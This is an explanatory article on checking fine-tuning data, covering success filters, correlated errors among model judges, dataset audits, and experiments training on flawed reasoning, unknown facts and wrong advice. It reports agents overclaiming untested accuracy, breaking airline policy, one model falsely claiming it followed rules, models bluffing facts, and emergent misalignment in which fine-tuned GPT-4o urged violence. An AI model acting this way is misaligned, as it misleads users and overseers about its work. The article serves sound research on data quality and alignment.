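In one pair, the teacher had to write a numerical solver, and both versions met the required error limit. Without extra instructions, the teacher also claimed that its solver was fourth-order accurate, meaning that halving the grid spacing cuts the error to about a sixteenth. An independent check showed second-order accuracy, meaning that halving the spacing cuts the error only to about a quarter. With the instructions, the teacher changed its method and confirmed fourth-order accuracy on successively finer grids. In another pair, the teacher had to identify a television episode from clues,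 and both searches found it. Without the instructions, the teacher kept guessing which award a clue referred to until it came across supporting records. With the instructions, it found the director in the episode credits and checked the clues against those credits.

A filter on success would keep all four trajectories. Across four training sets for terminal and search tasks, both members of a pair succeeded in 79% to 91% of cases, so a pass mark could not separate them. A student trained on the weaker versions would get practice in claiming accuracy it had not tested and in guessing until something fits. Mathematical solutions have the same problem: *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) attributes most flawed solutions to logical fallacies and guessing. (Later experiments test what a student learns from such reasoning.)

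Trajectories that end with the right answer can also contain faulty steps. In *GeoDisaster*, Hasan, Verma and colleagues (2026) trained a group of agents to analyse satellite images and maps of floods, fires and damaged buildings. A coordinating agent gives each specialist a contract that specifies its goal, the evidence it must use, the form of its output and the conditions for finishing. A program can then check each action against the contract. Hasan and colleagues point out that an agent may leave out required evidence or pass a malformed argument, and a later action may compensate for the mistake. They expected a model trained on such runs to learn to tolerate violations, so they replaced each faulty action with a valid one before fine-tuning.

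Demonstrations that include a mistake and a recovery are hard to classify. The recovery is useful because expert demonstrations seldom contain one, but the model also learns to copy the mistake.

How often successful runs break rules depends heavily on which rules one counts. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 customer-service trajectories (83%) where Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned full marks on the τ² benchmark. Across all of that model's trajectories, however, 449 of 723 violations were for writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbids but which rarely hurts anyone. Yu checked a different set of rules on the benchmark's airline tasks and found violations in only 10 of 189 successful runs in one batch and 17 of 98 in another.

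Some of the violations are serious. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 airline runs in which GPT-5 earned full marks but a model judge flagged violations. A closer analysis confirmed violations in 30 of the runs. GPT-5 had offered compensation that the policy did not allow, misstated the cancellation rules, or failed to carry out a transfer that the user had confirmed. In the other two runs, the judge had blamed GPT-5 for something the simulator did.

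An evaluator has to read the agent's actions, because its closing message may be false. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), judges examined 20 rule violations by the model Gemma 4 26B, and in 12 of them the model claimed to have followed the rules. Two other models never made such a false claim.

Some responses are faulty even when every statement in them is true. Suppose a user asks for today's exchange rate and the model has no way to look it up. If it gives a plausible number that turns out to be right, the response passes an accuracy check, but it is still an example of stating a fact the model couldn't know. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection audited responses to prompts about time-sensitive facts and to tasks that needed live data or unavailable tools. It removed those in which the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know or lacked the tool.

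### Model judges and the errors they share

Developers often rely on a model judge to check answers to prompts without an answer key and the individual steps of a trajectory. The judge's main weakness is that it may share the teacher's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family.

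Suppose a teacher gets 100 of 1,000 demonstrations wrong. A judge that misses a random tenth of these errors accepts 10 of them. If the judge makes the same mistakes as the teacher in 60 cases and misses a tenth of the other 40, it accepts 64. The 60 shared errors are also likely to be systematic, which makes them more harmful than random ones.

Using several judges helps less than one would expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measure this with an effective number of judges:

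effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Five open-weight models with two prompts each, counted as ten judges, had an average error correlation of 0.206, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

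This formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how accurate the majority is. On the examples that all the judges answered, the majority of the three frontier models was right 93% of the time, compared with 60% for the ten open-weight judges, so independence alone is not a good reason to choose weak judges. A different kind of judge may not add much independent evidence. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a decision model from another developer.

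Hossain and colleagues recommend having people label a small set of examples, then using those labels to measure each judge's accuracy and find mistakes the judges share. For demonstrations, that set should include long trajectories, since Reflection found that judges become less reliable as their input gets longer.

### Error rates in published datasets

Published audits of training data have found high error rates. The largest recent audit, *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026), sampled 1,000 random examples from each of seven instruction datasets with long documents. A language model split each answer into sentences, found the passages in the document that supported them, and judged whether each step followed from the passages and sentences it relied on. *Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models via Meta-Verification and Reflection Learning* (2025) re-checked ToolBench, a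 collection of requests and tool-use trajectories that ChatGPT helped to generate. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (2025) audited a much smaller sample from a synthetic advice dataset.

| Dataset | Fault | Share with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Seven long-document sets | Reasoning step without adequate support | 23.3% of steps |
| Seven long-document sets | At least one such step | 56.2% of examples |
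| Seven long-document sets | Part of the question unanswered | 10.2% of examples |
| ToolBench | Invalid request | 47.3% of requests |
| ToolBench | Inaccurate trajectory | 74.4% of trajectories |
| Synthetic advice | Clear factual error | 27.5% of 40 answers |

These figures do not give a typical error rate for instruction data, because each audit counted something different. Some of the figures are also more reliable than others. For the long-document sets, two people checked 346 of the examples and mostly agreed with the model's assessments. Quality varied widely among the seven sets. In LongAlpaca, 39% of the examples had more than half of their steps unsupported, while in LongAlign the average example had 90% of its steps supported. Answers with longer chains of reasoning tended to have a larger share of unsupported steps, so they need the closest checking.

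The ToolBench figures come from researchers who were introducing a cleaned version of the dataset, so they had some interest in finding faults in the original. By their own measure, 18.7% of the trajectories in the cleaned version were still inaccurate. The advice figure is based on 40 answers graded by a single model, and no person checked the grades. Its 95% interval runs from 16% to 43%, and even the low end is far above the 1% error rate that a sample of 300 with no errors would allow.

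### Checking coverage

The simplest check on coverage is to sort the examples into categories and count them. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) used a Llama model to label every example in two public instruction sets, Tulu and SmolTalk, by task, number of turns, quality and safety. The labels showed where the two sets overlapped and where each could fill gaps in the other.

A category's share of the training data depends on whether it is measured in examples or tokens. In the mixture table for one of Beam's specialist models, multi-turn conversations make up 15% of the examples but 25% of the tokens. Demonstrations of when to answer and when to abstain make up 0.9% of the examples but 0.03% of the tokens. The loss has a term for each response token, so the share of tokens better indicates how much a category contributes to training, while the number of examples better indicates how many different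 prompts the model has seen.

A category with many demonstrations can still cover a narrow range of tasks. The seven long-document sets all consist of questions about long texts, and Chen, Jia and colleagues found that the answers drew on only 12% of the document's sections on average. Answers about documents ten times as long used only about 40% more sections. In 43% of the examples, the answer included no intermediate reasoning. Most of these demonstrations therefore show a model how to find a few passages rather than how to work through a whole document.

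Categories drawn from the examples in a set also cannot show which kinds of example the set lacks. *When2Call* (2025) points out that two popular training sets for tool use, Hermes and APIGen, do not cover what a model should do when no tool call is appropriate. An evaluator who labelled every example in them by the tool it used would not notice this gap.

To find gaps like this, a developer needs evidence from outside the set, such as logs of real use. Reflection's WildChat prompts, which users wrote up to August 2025, are one example. Some followed the same template, so the team kept at most three identical prompts from each cluster. This made the prompt frequencies less representative of real use but left more room for other requests. Logs are also biased toward what the users of one product thought it could do, and people may ask a new agent for things nobody asked a chatbot.

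Random samples from logs also miss rare situations. Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 comes from someone closing the account of a relative who has died. A random set of 1,000 prompts omits this situation with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a situation comes up once in every 1,000 prompts, a random sample must contain about 3,000 prompts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. If ten situations are each this rare, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 prompts includes all of them is about 1%. Developers therefore have to list the rare cases in which a mistake would be serious and write or search for examples of each.

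For each restricted action, the list should include cases where it is permitted and cases where it is forbidden. Yu counted both for every tool that changed something. The safe trajectories in the banking tasks contained no legitimate use of the tool for sending money. After training, the agent's permitted uses of that tool on new tasks fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 trajectories. A simple count before training would have revealed that the legitimate uses were missing. This was preference training, which also pushes the model away from rejected examples, so SFT alone might have had a weaker effect.

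Coverage also depends on who selects and writes the examples. Reflection removed conversations containing any non-English text because it trained Beam mainly for use in English. *Soro* (2026) describes a model for Tajik, whose developers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write 40,000 examples in Tajik from local textbooks, Wikipedia and regional vocabulary lists. They checked several hundred of these, sampled from each subject in proportion to its size, and report a low defect rate. The examples cover local subject matter, but their explanations still come from a foreign model.

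When the right response is a matter of judgement, what counts as correct depends partly on whose responses are collected. In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on 303 people's responses about when to make an exception to a rule, some with written explanations. A model that matches these responses perfectly has learned what those people would do, but another group might have decided differently.

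### What inspection cannot show

Even after a thorough inspection, it can be hard to predict how examples will affect a model. In one of the *AutoMaster* experiments, an AI agent read the teacher's ordinary trajectories and, with feedback from earlier rounds, picked the 512 it considered most useful for training. A small student trained on this selection solved 17.6% of a set of terminal tasks, compared with 22.5% when trained on 512 randomly chosen successful trajectories. The difference is only about four tasks out of 89, and the selected examples did better in four of the other five comparisons, but careful selection did not guarantee a better student.

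Removing faulty examples may also change little. Yu trained one model on successful trajectories and others on only those that passed the rule checker. The first model broke the rules in 30.8% of its attacked test runs and the others in 28.8% on average, which is about the same given the variation between training runs. Studies of developers' own pipelines have also found that examples that pass every filter can still transfer a trait from the teacher model to the student.

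Chen, Sun and colleagues also trained students on identical trajectories with and without the extra instructions that had guided the teacher. No student saw those instructions during testing. The students trained with the instructions scored higher in all six comparisons, by 2.2 to 4.0 percentage points, even though the training prompts without them were more like the test prompts.

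## Experiments with wrong reasoning in the examples

Developers who collect reasoning traces usually discard the ones that end in a wrong answer. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) had a large reasoning model answer questions about short passages, then trained smaller models only on the traces with correct answers. They treated a correct answer as a sign that the whole trace was valid, though they acknowledge that this may not always be true. The trained models did far better than the untrained ones on a test of stereotyping, but this comparison doesn't show how much the filtering contributed. Measuring that would require training on the discarded traces as well.

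### Training on the discarded traces

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, took 3,000 maths problems and sampled 16 solutions to each from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Of the 48,000 traces, 22,222 ended in the right answer and 25,778 in a wrong one. They trained one copy of each student on the correct traces and another on the incorrect ones, then tested both on five maths benchmarks with 16 attempts at every problem. With the ordinary SFT loss, the average scores were:

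| Student | Before training | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Across the four students and two versions of the loss, training on incorrect traces gave 97.7% of the accuracy and 94.7% of the improvement that correct traces gave. The improvement is more informative, because the accuracy includes problems the students could already solve before training. For Llama-3.1-8B, for example, incorrect traces gave 91% of the accuracy but only 79% of the improvement.

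Training on correct traces and training on incorrect ones also gave similar scores on tests of science, general knowledge and programming. The scores were similar again when the traces were about science or came from a different teacher, Gemma3-12B. The gap was a little wider when Qwen3-4B wrote in its longer "thinking" mode, where the 4B student scored 46.5% with correct traces and 44.4% with incorrect ones.

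The incorrect set was 16% larger than the correct one, and it must have contained harder problems on average, because the teacher fails those more often. Either difference could have offset some of the harm from the errors.

Yu and colleagues also tested the students on the problems they had trained on. After training on incorrect traces, the 4B student's accuracy on these problems rose from 13.1% to 34.6%, nearly as high as the 36.4% it reached with correct traces. If it had matched the incorrect traces perfectly, it would have gotten every problem wrong, because none of its demonstrations contained a right answer. Three passes through the data evidently changed how the student worked through problems without making it memorize the wrong answers.

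Their explanation, the Behavioral Hypothesis, is that the student mainly learns how to organise a solution: how to break a problem down, carry each result forward and keep going over a long derivation. One of the incorrect traces shows how much of this can survive an error. The problem asks for the product 8/4 × 12/8 × … × 2008/2004. The teacher simplifies each fraction to (k + 1)/k and notices that neighbouring terms cancel, but starts counting at k = 2 instead of k = 1, so it gets 503/2 instead of 502. The rest of the method is worth copying. The traces averaged 1,337 tokens, so if a slip and its consequences took up 50 of them, about 96% of the terms in the loss would still come from sound text.

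Two other observations fit this account. The 1.7B student's answers averaged about 910 tokens before training, 1,570 after training on correct traces and 1,620 after training on incorrect ones, so it picked up the teacher's way of writing things out from either set. And when Yu and colleagues trained two larger students only on problems that those students could already solve at least seven times out of eight, the students improved about as much as when they trained on 3,000 random problems, so learning new answers can't explain much of that gain.

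Adding incorrect traces to a small set of correct ones can also improve results. With 512 correct traces, the 1.7B student averaged 20.4%; adding five incorrect traces for each correct one raised this to 26.4%. The larger set had six times as many traces, so this shows only that adding incorrect traces was better than adding none. The benefit shrank as the number of correct traces grew.

### What a correctness filter removes

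In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to write shorter traces, and report that filtering out traces with wrong answers made a model worse. A model trained on all 1,000 traces scored 50.0% on AIME25 and 53.3% on HMMT25, two maths competitions. A model trained on only the 421 traces with right answers scored 43.3% and 33.3%.

This is weak evidence about correctness. The unfiltered set had more than twice as many examples, and each competition has only 30 problems, so the gaps are two problems on one and six on the other. The model scored 73.3% on AIME25 before this training, so fine-tuning on either set lowered its accuracy there.

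Filtering for correctness narrowed the set's coverage. The filter disproportionately removed long, exploratory traces on difficult problems, and the standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300. A developer who wants correct traces can keep the hard problems in the set by sampling more solutions to each until one is correct.

### Closeness to the student's own writing

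Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, compared traces from Gemma-2-27B with correct solutions written by people. The student Gemma-2-2B got 17% of a set of competition maths problems right after training on the human solutions, 19% after training on the teacher's wrong ones, and 23% after training on its right ones. On easier school problems the figures were 29%, 40% and 38%. (These are the best test scores at any point in training, which flatters every condition a little.)

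They argue that the student learns more easily from text that resembles its own. At the start of training on the competition problems, its loss was 0.86 on the human solutions but only 0.57 to 0.58 on the teacher's, whether right or wrong. To test the idea, they had the teacher paraphrase the human solutions without changing the content. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised accuracy from 17% to 20% for the 2B student and from 30% to 37% for a 9B student, which had reached only 34% with the teacher's own correct traces. However, the paraphrases were barely closer to the student's writing as measured by perplexity, which fell from 3.996 to 3.873. The teacher may have improved the solutions in another way, such as by laying out the steps more clearly. Similarly, Fan and colleagues got better results with traces from the model being trained than with traces from the stronger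 DeepSeek-R1, though on the same two small tests.

Comparing a model's wrong traces with people's correct ones changes both the author and the correctness. Comparing the teacher's own correct and wrong traces better isolates the effect of correctness, and in that comparison the correct traces usually gave better results. They led to higher scores on the competition problems and, for all three students, on programming tasks, but to scores a point or two lower on the school problems.

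Correct traces had a much larger advantage on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Gemma-2-2B solved 36% of puzzles after training on correct traces and 16% after training on wrong ones. The other two student models scored 38% versus 21%, and 34% versus 18%. Before training, none of the three could solve any of these puzzles without worked examples in the prompt.

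The labels "right" and "wrong" also describe the reasoning poorly. Chandra and colleagues read ten of the teacher's traces of each kind. Four of the ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed, while six of the ten with wrong answers had only minor problems. In one trace, the teacher was counting the ways to choose a programme of courses and included some combinations twice, but still reached the correct total of 9. With this much overlap between the two sets, one would expect the students trained on them to be similar.

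So they also made the teacher write traces that were bad throughout, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct ones. Accuracy fell steadily:

| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | Accuracy of Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| All | 8% |

The student had scored 12% before training, so training only on these traces made it worse. Yet the flawed traces were about as close to the student's own writing as the correct ones, with a starting loss of 0.59. Familiar text may be easier to learn from, but that doesn't make up for reasoning that is wrong throughout.

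### Right answers after broken steps

Other researchers have tried the reverse, keeping every final answer right but making the steps that lead to it wrong. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each demonstration contained a maze, a record of how A*, a standard search algorithm, explored it, and a correct path. In the swapped version of the data, the search record came from a different maze.

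On new mazes of the kind used in training, a model trained on paths alone found a valid path 10.0% of the time. Adding matching search records to the training examples raised this to 79.9%, and adding swapped records raised it to 83.3%. For a second type of maze, the model trained with matching records reached 56.2% and the one trained with swapped records reached 89.1%. When the models trained on swapped records found a correct path, the search record they wrote before it was never valid for that maze. Valmeekam and colleagues report largely similar results from fine-tuning a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B.

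A swapped record still has the right form and contains some general information about mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues think that consistency matters more than meaning, because accuracy fell when only some of the records were swapped and recovered as the share of swapped records approached 100%. A model trained on a mixture cannot predict whether the next record should match the maze.

Swapping traces between problems did much more damage in Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*. Their synthetic school maths problems define quantities in terms of one another, so a program can check whether each step of a trace uses the right quantities. They trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems needing up to 15 operations and tested them on problems needing up to 23. Some models learned from traces that belonged to other problems, and others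 from traces whose opening sentences had been scrambled into a random string of the same words and numbers.

| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| First 50% scrambled | 93.5% | 42.9% | 18.4% | 15.0% |
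| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

A program that always answered zero would score about 15%, so the lowest figures here show almost no ability. Training on swapped traces gave a respectable score in the first column only because short problems dominate that average, and even that score was lower than the one from training without traces. Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences, which destroyed about a fifth of the tokens, made no difference to accuracy, although none of that model's traces passed the check. Scrambling 30% lowered accuracy a lot, but the model still did far better than one trained without traces, so the intact part of the trace evidently helped.

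Irrelevant traces therefore helped a great deal with mazes but not at all with long calculations. It isn't clear why, but the maze result doesn't apply to every task.

The results are also mixed for pretrained models. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) fine-tuned small models to answer questions about a given text. Each trace named the type of question and quoted the facts needed to answer it. In the incorrect traces, both the type and the facts were wrong, but the final answer was right. The questions came from CoTemp, which asks about events that overlap in time; MARCO, which consists of real search queries; and bAbI, which contains simple reasoning puzzles.

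| Dataset and student | No trace | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp, Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| MARCO, Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO, Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI, Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI, Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

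Training on correct traces beat training on incorrect ones in four of the seven comparisons. Training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five of the seven, so the students often had little to gain from these short, formulaic traces. On CoTemp, the two small students did better with incorrect traces, while the larger one did better with correct traces.

### What final accuracy leaves out

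A student can keep its accuracy and still learn to write false reasoning. On CoTemp, Qwen3-1.7B named the right type of question 47% of the time after training on correct traces and 20% of the time after training on incorrect ones. It quoted the right facts 79% and 57% of the time. Its answers were better in the second case, but anyone who read the traces to find out why it gave an answer would have been misled more often. (MARCO was an exception in one respect: there, both students quoted the right passage more often after training on incorrect traces.)

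Training only on valid traces doesn't guarantee valid reasoning either. Puduppully and colleagues measured what share of the correct answers from a model trained this way came with an invalid trace. It was 0.5% on problems with 15 operations, 7.5% with 20, and 31.6% with 23. On those hardest problems, just over half of the invalid traces were well formed and had no arithmetic errors. Finding the fault in these traces required comparing them with the problem, and it was usually a step that used the wrong quantity. Such a step can still give the right result if the two quantities are equal, for example if both are 21.

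Reinforcement learning can widen this gap. Valmeekam and colleagues applied it to their maze models after the first round of training. For the model trained on matching search records for the second type of maze, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths that came with a valid search record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Validity stayed at about 98% for the first type of maze, so reinforcement learning doesn't always reduce it.

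Reasoning that helps a student model may also be hard for people to read. Bhambri and colleagues recruited 100 people and showed each of them one kind of trace. The participants rated whether the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion. Long traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.31 out of 5, and the short, correct traces from the previous experiment scored 4.86. Training on the DeepSeek-R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for all but one of the student models, and training on the short traces gave the lowest.

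### Does structure matter more than correctness?

Yu and colleagues cite an earlier argument by Li and colleagues (2025) that the structure of a trace is what a model needs to learn from it. Their own results support a limited version of this claim, in which a mostly reliable teacher makes occasional errors. They acknowledge this limit, since many of their incorrect traces were nearly correct. The thoroughly flawed traces in *Shape of Thought* also looked like worked solutions, but they did serious harm. Chandra and colleagues cite Havrilla and Iyer (2024), who found that many isolated miscalculations do little harm, but even a few errors that corrupt all the later steps hurt performance.

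The student models could also solve much of the mathematics already. Before training, Qwen3-4B got a problem right in 19.1% of its attempts, but it solved 62.8% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training on correct traces raised the share solved at least once to 69.6%, and training on incorrect traces raised it to 69.5%. Most of the improvement therefore came from more reliably solving problems that the model could already solve occasionally. Incorrect traces can help with that because the facts come from the model rather than the traces. On Countdown, where the student models began with almost no ability, correct traces produced about twice as much improvement as incorrect ones.

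The errors in these experiments were also scattered over many problems. Unlike the inheritance tax example, none of the experiments trained on one mistake repeated throughout a subject. A flawed algebra solution also still contains much correct algebra, but wrong advice may contain nothing worth copying.

A developer who cares only about final answers and has few correct traces can reasonably keep some with small errors. If people are going to read the reasoning, the case for checking the steps is much stronger, and a filter on final answers doesn't check them, as the four flawed traces out of ten show. Student models do copy patterns in the traces they learn from. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on valid traces that worked out every quantity in the problem, needed or not, only 40% of its own traces on 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9%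 for the model trained on concise traces.

The developer then has to measure the validity of the student's reasoning separately from the accuracy of its answers, on problems harder than those in the training set, and again after any reinforcement learning. Even a valid trace may not describe how the model reached its answer, and Puduppully and colleagues did not try to measure whether it does. For readability, Bhambri and colleagues suggest training explanations for users separately from the reasoning the model uses to reach its answers. A clear explanation can make an invalid trace look convincing, so any check on validity should use the original trace.

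## Experiments with wrong facts and harmful advice

Suppose a demonstration gives the correct birthplace of an obscure footballer who never appeared in the model's pretraining data. The example would pass every factual check. The model may learn the fact, but it may also learn to name a plausible town whenever someone asks where a person was born.

### True answers that the student does not know

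In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) found that models trained to imitate stronger chatbots copied their style more than their accuracy. They were among several researchers who suggested, before anyone had measured the effect, that training a model on facts it doesn't know might teach it to make things up.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, with short factual questions such as "Where is Paris located?" They first checked which questions the model could already answer. They asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time took its most likely answer and 16 sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these 170 answers was right. This was the case for 36% of the collection.

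They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size, some of known facts and others of unknown ones, and tested it on different facts. Lower test accuracy therefore means the model got worse at using what it already knew. "Short" training stopped when accuracy on a validation set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and "long" training ran for 50 passes.

| Facts in the training set | All test questions, short | All test questions, long | Best-known facts, short | Best-known facts, long |
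|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on facts it hadn't known, the model gave wrong answers to 44% of the questions it had reliably answered before, even though every answer in its training set was true.

The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. In mixed sets, removing the unknown facts made almost no difference after short training but helped a lot after long training. Gekhman and colleagues summarise this with a fitted equation:

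accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

The two fractions include only examples that the model has learned to answer correctly. If half the set is unknown and the model learns all of it, the last term lowers accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy with such a set fell by a similar amount between short and long training, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

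The researchers also replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it got 36% of the test questions right and 22% wrong, compared with 43% and 57% without the change. It made far fewer errors but withheld some answers it would have got right.

### Bluffing or interference

The usual explanation for why true answers have this effect is that the model learns to present guesses as facts. It can lower its loss on an unknown fact either by memorising it or by giving more probability to any answer of the right type, such as the name of a town. The second method lowers the loss on every such question at once, and nothing in the data discourages it. Gekhman and colleagues favoured this explanation because the harm extended to kinds of question that were not in the training set. They also cite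 Kang and colleagues (2024), who found that models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses to unfamiliar questions in their training data.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen and Llama models but favour a different explanation, that new facts interfere with similar facts already stored in the network. To test this, they taught a model which countries invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. Learning 10,000 places with codes lowered accuracy on real places by 2.1 percentage points, while learning 10,000 with realistic names lowered it by 10.3. Names that mixed the two styles fell in between, with larger drops for names whose internal representations in the model were closer to those of real cities. With a million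 places, the drop was 39 points for realistic names and at most 4 for codes.

They argue that if the model had simply learned to bluff, both kinds of name should have done the same harm. In their simplified mathematical model of memory, learning that Bergadena is in Greece pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece in proportion to how much the representations of Bergadena and Milan overlap. The representation of a code overlaps with almost nothing, so learning a false location for a code barely changes the answer for Milan.

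This is good evidence that interference happens, but it doesn't rule out bluffing. A model can easily tell a random code from a city name, so it might learn to guess only when it sees a code. The test also measures lost knowledge, whereas bluffing would do the most harm on questions the model could never answer. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that after a model learns new facts, the answers it has just learned become more probable even in irrelevant contexts, which neither explanation fully accounts for.

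The effect is smaller in ordinary instruction data. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction set, its accuracy on facts outside the set fell 2.6 points. Penalizing the model for drifting from an earlier copy of itself prevented this loss. In the experiment with real facts, the same penalty cut the drop from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. Stopping training early, leaving out facts the model doesn't know, and including demonstrations that decline to answer also help, but each of these means giving up on teaching some or all of the new facts.

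### How much wrong advice does it take?

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, in which 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the answers were correct. (Jian Ouyang is not the Ouyang of the InstructGPT paper.) The errors were obvious or subtle, except in code, where they were all obvious. A model judge then graded the fine-tuned models' answers to about 100 questions on the same subject and to a separate set of questions designed to reveal harmful attitudes.

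| Share of wrong examples | Code, obvious errors | Finance, obvious errors | Law, obvious errors | Law, subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 90 | 85 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 41 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table gives the number of poor or dangerous answers per 100 or so questions. The abstract says that 10–25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance in the subject, and the conclusion extends this claim to safety. But the results section calls the effects of the same proportions "insignificant", and the table supports the results section. The lead author works for Invisible Technologies, which sells data services and so has a commercial interest in the finding that small amounts of bad data do serious harm.

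One score does drop sharply when only a small share of the data is wrong. GPT-4o's answers on finance earned the top grade 89 times before fine-tuning and only 16 times after training on data that was 10% wrong. But they earned it 17 times after training on data that was 50% wrong, so the errors can't explain much of the drop. The fine-tuning examples may have taught GPT-4o to give plainer answers. The experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a model fine-tuned on entirely correct data. The "100% correct" point in its graphs is GPT-4o without any fine-tuning.

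Training on half-wrong data may have done so little harm partly because Ouyang and colleagues tested the models at a temperature of 0. At that setting, a model picks the most likely next token, and scattered errors in the training data rarely make a wrong answer more likely than the right one. A user who samples at an ordinary temperature could see more of those errors.

Harmful answers to unrelated questions appeared only at the highest doses. With 90% subtle errors, their rate was 38.9% for the finance model and 46.5% for the legal one. With 75% it was 5.0% and zero, and with 50% or less it was zero for both. The coding models gave none at any dose. (The table for the health models repeats the finance figures, so it is no help.)

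In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found harm at a much lower share of bad examples. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o, using mixtures of 6,000 examples. The model began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions when 25% of the mixture was subtly wrong health advice. With insecure code, the share had to reach 75%. The two groups used different questions, graders and training data, so their thresholds aren't directly comparable.

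The rest of the dataset also matters. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B on equal numbers of bad medical answers and ordinary chat examples. On a standard set of 56 questions, 28.5% of the model's coherent answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. Deleting half of the bad medical answers lowered this only to 26.3%. The chat examples contained little about medicine, so they didn't correct the bad medical advice. In the other two experiments, the good examples were correct answers on the same subject as the bad ones. A developer who knows only that 25% of a dataset is wrong therefore can't predict the result.

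### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, were the first to report that training on narrow bad examples can make a model harmful in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing an undisclosed security hole. Although the examples had nothing to do with ethics or people, the fine-tuned model suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for eradicating humanity. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

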